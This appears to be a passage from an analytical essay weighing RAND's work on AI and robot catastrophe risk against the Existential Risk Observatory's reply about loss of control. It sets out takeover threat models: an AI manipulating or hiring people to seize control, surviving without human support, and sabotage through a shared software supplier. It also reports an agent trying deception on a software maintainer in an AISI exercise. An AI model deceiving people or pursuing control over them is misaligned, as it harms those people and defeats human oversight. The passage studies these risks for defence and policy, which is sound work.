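They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. They recommend specialised robots over general-purpose ones, with no more speed, strength or computing power than the job requires. They also suggest allowing software updates only while a robot is parked and wired to an authorised station, and giving authorised people a secure way to take control. A robot that malfunctions should move to a place where it can stop safely, which some of Waymo's cars failed to do in San Francisco.

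Limits on strength and speed reduce the harm each robot can do, even if the software fails in all of them. Wired updates would probably slow the spread of a bad update, because robots would plug in at different times. But if every robot eventually receives the same program, a fault that stays hidden long enough will still reach them all. Vermeer and colleagues also acknowledge that inspectors would struggle to check so many machines, and that most restrictions would have some economic cost.

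### Whether loss of control is the better question

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND's extinction analysis, argues that RAND applied the wrong test. An AI that first took control from people could bring about extinction later, by any means and at any pace, so it would not need to kill everyone in one operation.

The reply's main premise is that taking control requires far less violence than extinction. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and led the country to surrender. The general point is sound, since conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. But the bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, and a German army was there to occupy the country. Britain did not surrender after bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians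 in 1940 and 1941. The number of deaths alone is therefore a poor guide to when a population gives up, and an AI would need a substitute for the occupying army.

The reply suggests that an AI could get people to do that work by hiring them or manipulating their beliefs. This is plausible for small tasks whose purpose isn't obvious. It is less plausible for a large operation, because each person involved may notice something wrong, refuse or warn others. In AISI's exercise, a software maintainer refused when an agent tried deception. RAND's list also includes persuading people to help, so the two sides agree that an AI would depend on people at first, but disagree about how easily it could get their help.

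The third premise is that people who lost control of an AI would probably never regain it. One of the reply's defenders writes in the comments that the AI would then have "billions of years" to carry out its plans. If so, the practical obstacles RAND describes matter much less, because the AI could overcome them one at a time. But the Netherlands was freed from German occupation after five years, with help from countries Germany had not conquered. Others could probably help to reverse a loss of control that covered one company or country, though a worldwide loss might be permanent if the AI no longer needed people.

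Another objection in the reply is that RAND considered only three dangers, although a much more intelligent system might find others. This objection fairly limits RAND's conclusion, but it's hard to test. Commenters complained that the reply contains no concrete counterexample and argued that even a superhuman AI would have limited tools. The Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it.

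On balance, the reply is right that loss of control is more useful to assess than extinction, partly because people could detect it earlier and still act. But the reply doesn't show that extinction would be likely to follow. RAND has also studied loss of control separately. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) advises governments and developers on preparing for it, and RAND has designed an exercise in which officials respond to an AI that controls physical systems.

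### Who keeps the machines running

AI systems run on computers that need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and people still do most of the work of supplying them. An AI that caused a lasting blackout would eventually cut off its own computers too. This is why RAND lists survival without human support as a separate requirement, and it is probably the hardest of the four to meet today. Restoring power on the night of the Iberian blackout, for example, required staff at many companies in several countries to coordinate, and to try other routes when black starts failed.

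This dependence gives little protection against accidents, because an agent that misreads a sensor isn't weighing its own survival. It also doesn't deter someone who uses AI to attack a power station and doesn't care what happens to the AI afterwards.

It may also weaken over time. Vermeer and colleagues warn that if robots take over repair work, the trained people needed to restore services after a failure might be in short supply. That shortage would matter only if the robots were out of action, or unsafe to use, when people most needed repairs. Handing repair work to robots would also bring an AI closer to managing without people. Keeping human repair crews therefore shortens ordinary outages and preserves a practical limit on what an AI could do alone.

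In the ten-plant example, having five crews instead of two would get the last plant running after two weeks instead of five, which could keep a serious accident from becoming a catastrophe.

The extra crews would also be useful after smaller, more frequent accidents. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are so tightly linked that a failure leaves little time to respond. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more frequent. Most would be much smaller than a national catastrophe, but together they could cancel out much of the economic benefit of AI. Jackson therefore argues that countries able to absorb and repair the damage may do better in the long run than those that adopt AI first.

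### What else goes when people go

Removing people also removes their delays, their mistakes and the chance that one of them is a saboteur. The Iberian blackout is good evidence about delay, because operators could not switch the reactors in time and automatic equipment probably could have. But the panel recommends automating only that one fast task. People would stay in charge of planning and restoration, and would practise restoration more.

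Human error is a stronger reason to automate. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Automation would also reduce accidents at the ten plants. If a bad command arrived once a year, the separate staff would let it damage about 100 plants in a century, counting repeat damage. The better agent would let it damage about ten, all in a single event. Rejecting the agent because of that worst case would mean accepting about 90 more accidents, some of which might kill people.

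That is a good trade if the region can cope with losing all ten plants at once, but a bad one if the loss would cut off something people can't live without. The same agent could therefore be a sensible choice for ten paint factories but reckless for the only ten plants that make a country's chlorine, which is used to make water safe to drink.

Sabotage follows the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 plants each have ten employees with enough access to cause serious damage, and one such person in 100,000 tries it in a given year. Across all the plants, there would be about one act of sabotage every ten years. If AI agents replaced these employees, and ten people at the supplier could change the agents' software, the same rate per person would mean one act of sabotage every 10,000 years, but it could affect all 1,000 plants, so the average number of plants affected each year would be the same.

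The supplier could improve those odds by vetting its ten people far more thoroughly than 1,000 owners can vet 10,000, and by requiring two of them to approve every change. But an outsider who broke into the supplier might gain the same access without persuading any of the ten to help. Owners could limit the damage by having their own staff approve each update on site and by installing it on different days from one another, but this would bring back some of the people and delay that the agents had removed.
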